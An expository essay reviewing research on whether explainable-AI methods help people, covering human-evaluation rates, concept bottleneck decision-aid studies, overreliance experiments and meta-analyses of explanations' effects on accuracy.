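Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. With a librarian's help, they searched Scopus, a database of research papers and preprints, for English-language titles and abstracts that mentioned explainable AI or a similar phrase, leaving out reviews. They then narrowed the results to 253 papers by requiring a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of the 253, setting aside 16 as off topic and finding no human evaluation in another 109.

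The narrower search misses many studies because its list of phrases doesn't include "user study". For example, it would have missed Bansal and colleagues' experiment with 1,626 participants, because the paper's abstract contains "user studies" but none of the listed phrases. It would also miss papers that test people but report this only in the main text. Some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test on ordinary users might be irrelevant.

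Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure from 0.7% to only 7%. But the error could be larger. In a survey they cite, Nauta and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had evaluated a method with users. The samples differ, so the true share remains uncertain, but 0.7% is probably far too low. Even so, most papers still don't seem to test their methods on people.

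The count is also generous because it included any human evaluation. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some simply asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one.

### Concept bottlenecks as decision aids

Most experiments on concept bottleneck models have taken corrections from a dataset's labels. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had people make them. Their two studies, with 705 participants in all, used the same design. Each participant classified ten items and received one of four levels of support:

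1. no help
2. the model's predicted label
3. the label and the concepts the model had detected
4. the label and concepts that the participant could change to see a new prediction

In one study, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model's six concepts included time pressure and a request to reply. In the other, people told two species of sparrow apart using six visual concepts, such as a striped chest and a white throat. The researchers chose ten items so that the model was right about eight, and they never told participants whether their answers were correct.

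| Support | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People did better on emails with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the differences between the three were too small to be reliable. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were correct 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The overall figures imply that both groups were correct about 87% of the time when the model was right, so the concepts seem to have helped people catch the model's errors without making them doubt its good advice.

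Being able to edit the concepts gave participants no added benefit on emails. They changed 22% of the concepts that disagreed with the dataset's annotations and 9% of those that agreed, so they mostly changed the right ones. But they were no more accurate on emails whose concepts they had changed.

In the bird study, by contrast, only the two groups with concepts were reliably more accurate than people without help. Most of their advantage came from birds that the model had classified correctly, where they scored about 90%, compared with 85% for the label alone and 74% for no help. On birds that the model got wrong, people with editable concepts scored 60%. The overall figures suggest that people without help scored somewhat higher, although no difference on these birds was statistically reliable. The concepts may therefore have helped here mainly by leading people to accept the model's correct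 labels.

Editing was associated with better results for birds. Participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had changed none. In both studies, about a third of those who could edit never did. Excluding these people raises the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone.

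That last comparison is weaker than it looks. Random assignment makes the four groups alike, but excluding the people who never edited may leave a group that was more attentive from the start. Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so attentiveness is unlikely to explain the whole result. It could still matter more in an unfamiliar task, where looking closely at a picture helps.

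They conclude that concept bottlenecks help most when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people interact with them. These conditions fit the results, but they come from comparing two studies that differed in several ways. Showing the same birds to two groups, one with clear concepts and the other with vague ones, would test the second condition directly. The setup also favored concept bottlenecks, because the researchers checked by hand that every concept was visible in the bird pictures, and six concepts are few enough to take in. Ramaswamy's participants overlooked many of the concepts on longer lists.

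Trust moved in the opposite direction from the bank example. In both studies, the people who edited concepts rated the model lower than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice. In the bird study, they were also the most accurate participants. They had probably seen some of the model's mistakes, and a designer who judged the system by trust would have counted their lower ratings against it.

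### Earlier experiments

#### A visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 people in total. Seeing the pricing model's formula made participants worse at noticing large mistakes, even though the formula made one of those mistakes easy to explain. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

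The later experiments suggest that people may have missed this because the formula gave them too much to take in. When participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes just as well as those who didn't. In the last experiment, participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms made better estimates, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage.

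Here too, people's confidence in a model was a poor predictor of how closely they followed its advice. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw an eight-feature black box, but they followed its advice no more closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

#### Teams that could beat the model

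Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the models in these studies were much more accurate than the participants. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such a model will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them judge its advice.

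They therefore chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Highlighting the words behind the answer gave no further improvement (88%).

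For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. For the book reviews, though, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of those errors were obvious to people anyway.

The researchers also tried highlights chosen by a person, and explanations supporting the second-best answer whenever the model's confidence was low. Neither raised accuracy significantly. But for beer reviews, 70% of participants who received both called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score.

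#### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied overreliance in *To Trust or to Think*. Overreliance means following wrong advice even when one would have done better alone. They argue that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the system's competence, and that the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated each one's carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavor. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to revise it.

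These delays and extra steps significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more from the designs, so a hospital or bank that adopted them might help some staff more than others.

### What the combined studies show

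Individual experiments vary so much that researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between options. It measured effects as the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If that spread is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

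| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI advice against unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. With a spread of 10 points, the explanations add less than one percentage point. Even that may be too high, because effects were largest in the studies at greatest risk of bias. In studies at low risk, the effect of adding explanations was 0.05, not distinguishable from zero. Explanations based on important features, examples and counterfactuals did not differ reliably.

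A small average effect can conceal larger gains and losses, and individual studies do report gains. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) had 4,302 people sort radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies that measured them, and greater trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. These counts don't show how large the gains were or how much the explanations contributed. In one of the positive studies, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, but some or all of that rise could have come from the AI's answers.

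Haag's result also provides little evidence about models that are interpretable by design. Most of the explanations in his sample were post-hoc, and he excluded studies that gave people explanations only after a task, to help them learn for the next one.

People may make better decisions with AI help if they get the chance to learn from feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people with AI help did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Only ten of the 74 studies had told participants the right answer after each case.

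People and models together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone when people had explanations but no feedback on outcomes, with an effect of −0.31. The estimate was +0.30 when people had both, but its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations. It is plausible that feedback makes explanations more useful, since people who learn the outcomes can find out which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

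However, no study in the sample varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. In Bansal's experiment, participants who saw explanations did no better than those who saw a confidence score, even though all participants received feedback after every item.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many of these results occur because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no reason to check it. The researchers tested this with mazes, where following a suggested path is much faster than finding one, and found that explanations could reduce overreliance when they made a difficult answer easy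 to check.

A rough calculation shows how the effort and the chance of finding an error work together. If checking one case takes c minutes, the model errs in a share e of cases, and a check reveals a share d of those errors, then

minutes per error found = c / (e × d)

Suppose the bank's model errs in one case out of five. Reviewing a file from scratch takes 30 minutes and reveals every error, so staff spend an average of 150 minutes per error found. Checking the missed payments listed in an explanation takes two minutes. If half of the model's errors come from faulty payment records, this check takes an average of 20 minutes per error found. But if the records are always correct and the model errs by giving them too much weight, the check finds nothing. Staff would confirm that the payments were missed and accept the wrong advice with more confidence.

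In Bansal's tasks, explanations could do little to make the model's answers easier to check. People needed about 17 seconds to judge a review, and checking whether the highlighted words were representative meant reading most of it anyway. The logic questions took around a minute each, but the explanation was a short argument for the model's answer, and a well-made argument for a wrong answer doesn't expose the error. Participants in HIVE similarly found many visual explanations of wrong predictions convincing.

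The theory fits the bird task better than the email task. Most people can't name a sparrow species, but they can see at a glance whether its chest has stripes. Deciding whether an email creates "time pressure" takes more thought, and two careful readers might disagree. This could explain why editing concepts was associated with better answers for birds but not for emails. It doesn't explain why fixed concepts helped people resist the model's errors on emails, where checking should have been harder. Perhaps an implausible list of concepts made people reread the email, but the study didn't test this.

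Even a quick check doesn't help if people don't think to make it. In the apartment experiments, many participants compared the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms only after a warning, though doing so takes a second.

An explanation can also help people decide whether to do a task themselves or delegate it. In the experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could hand each prediction over to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively without having to check its answers one at a time.

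Readers also need relevant knowledge to spot a model's error from an explanation. A doctor who reads that a model treats asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia has the training to see that something is wrong. If a model relied on a bone pattern in a knee X-ray that medicine has no name for, the same doctor could read an equally faithful explanation and have no medical knowledge to check it against.
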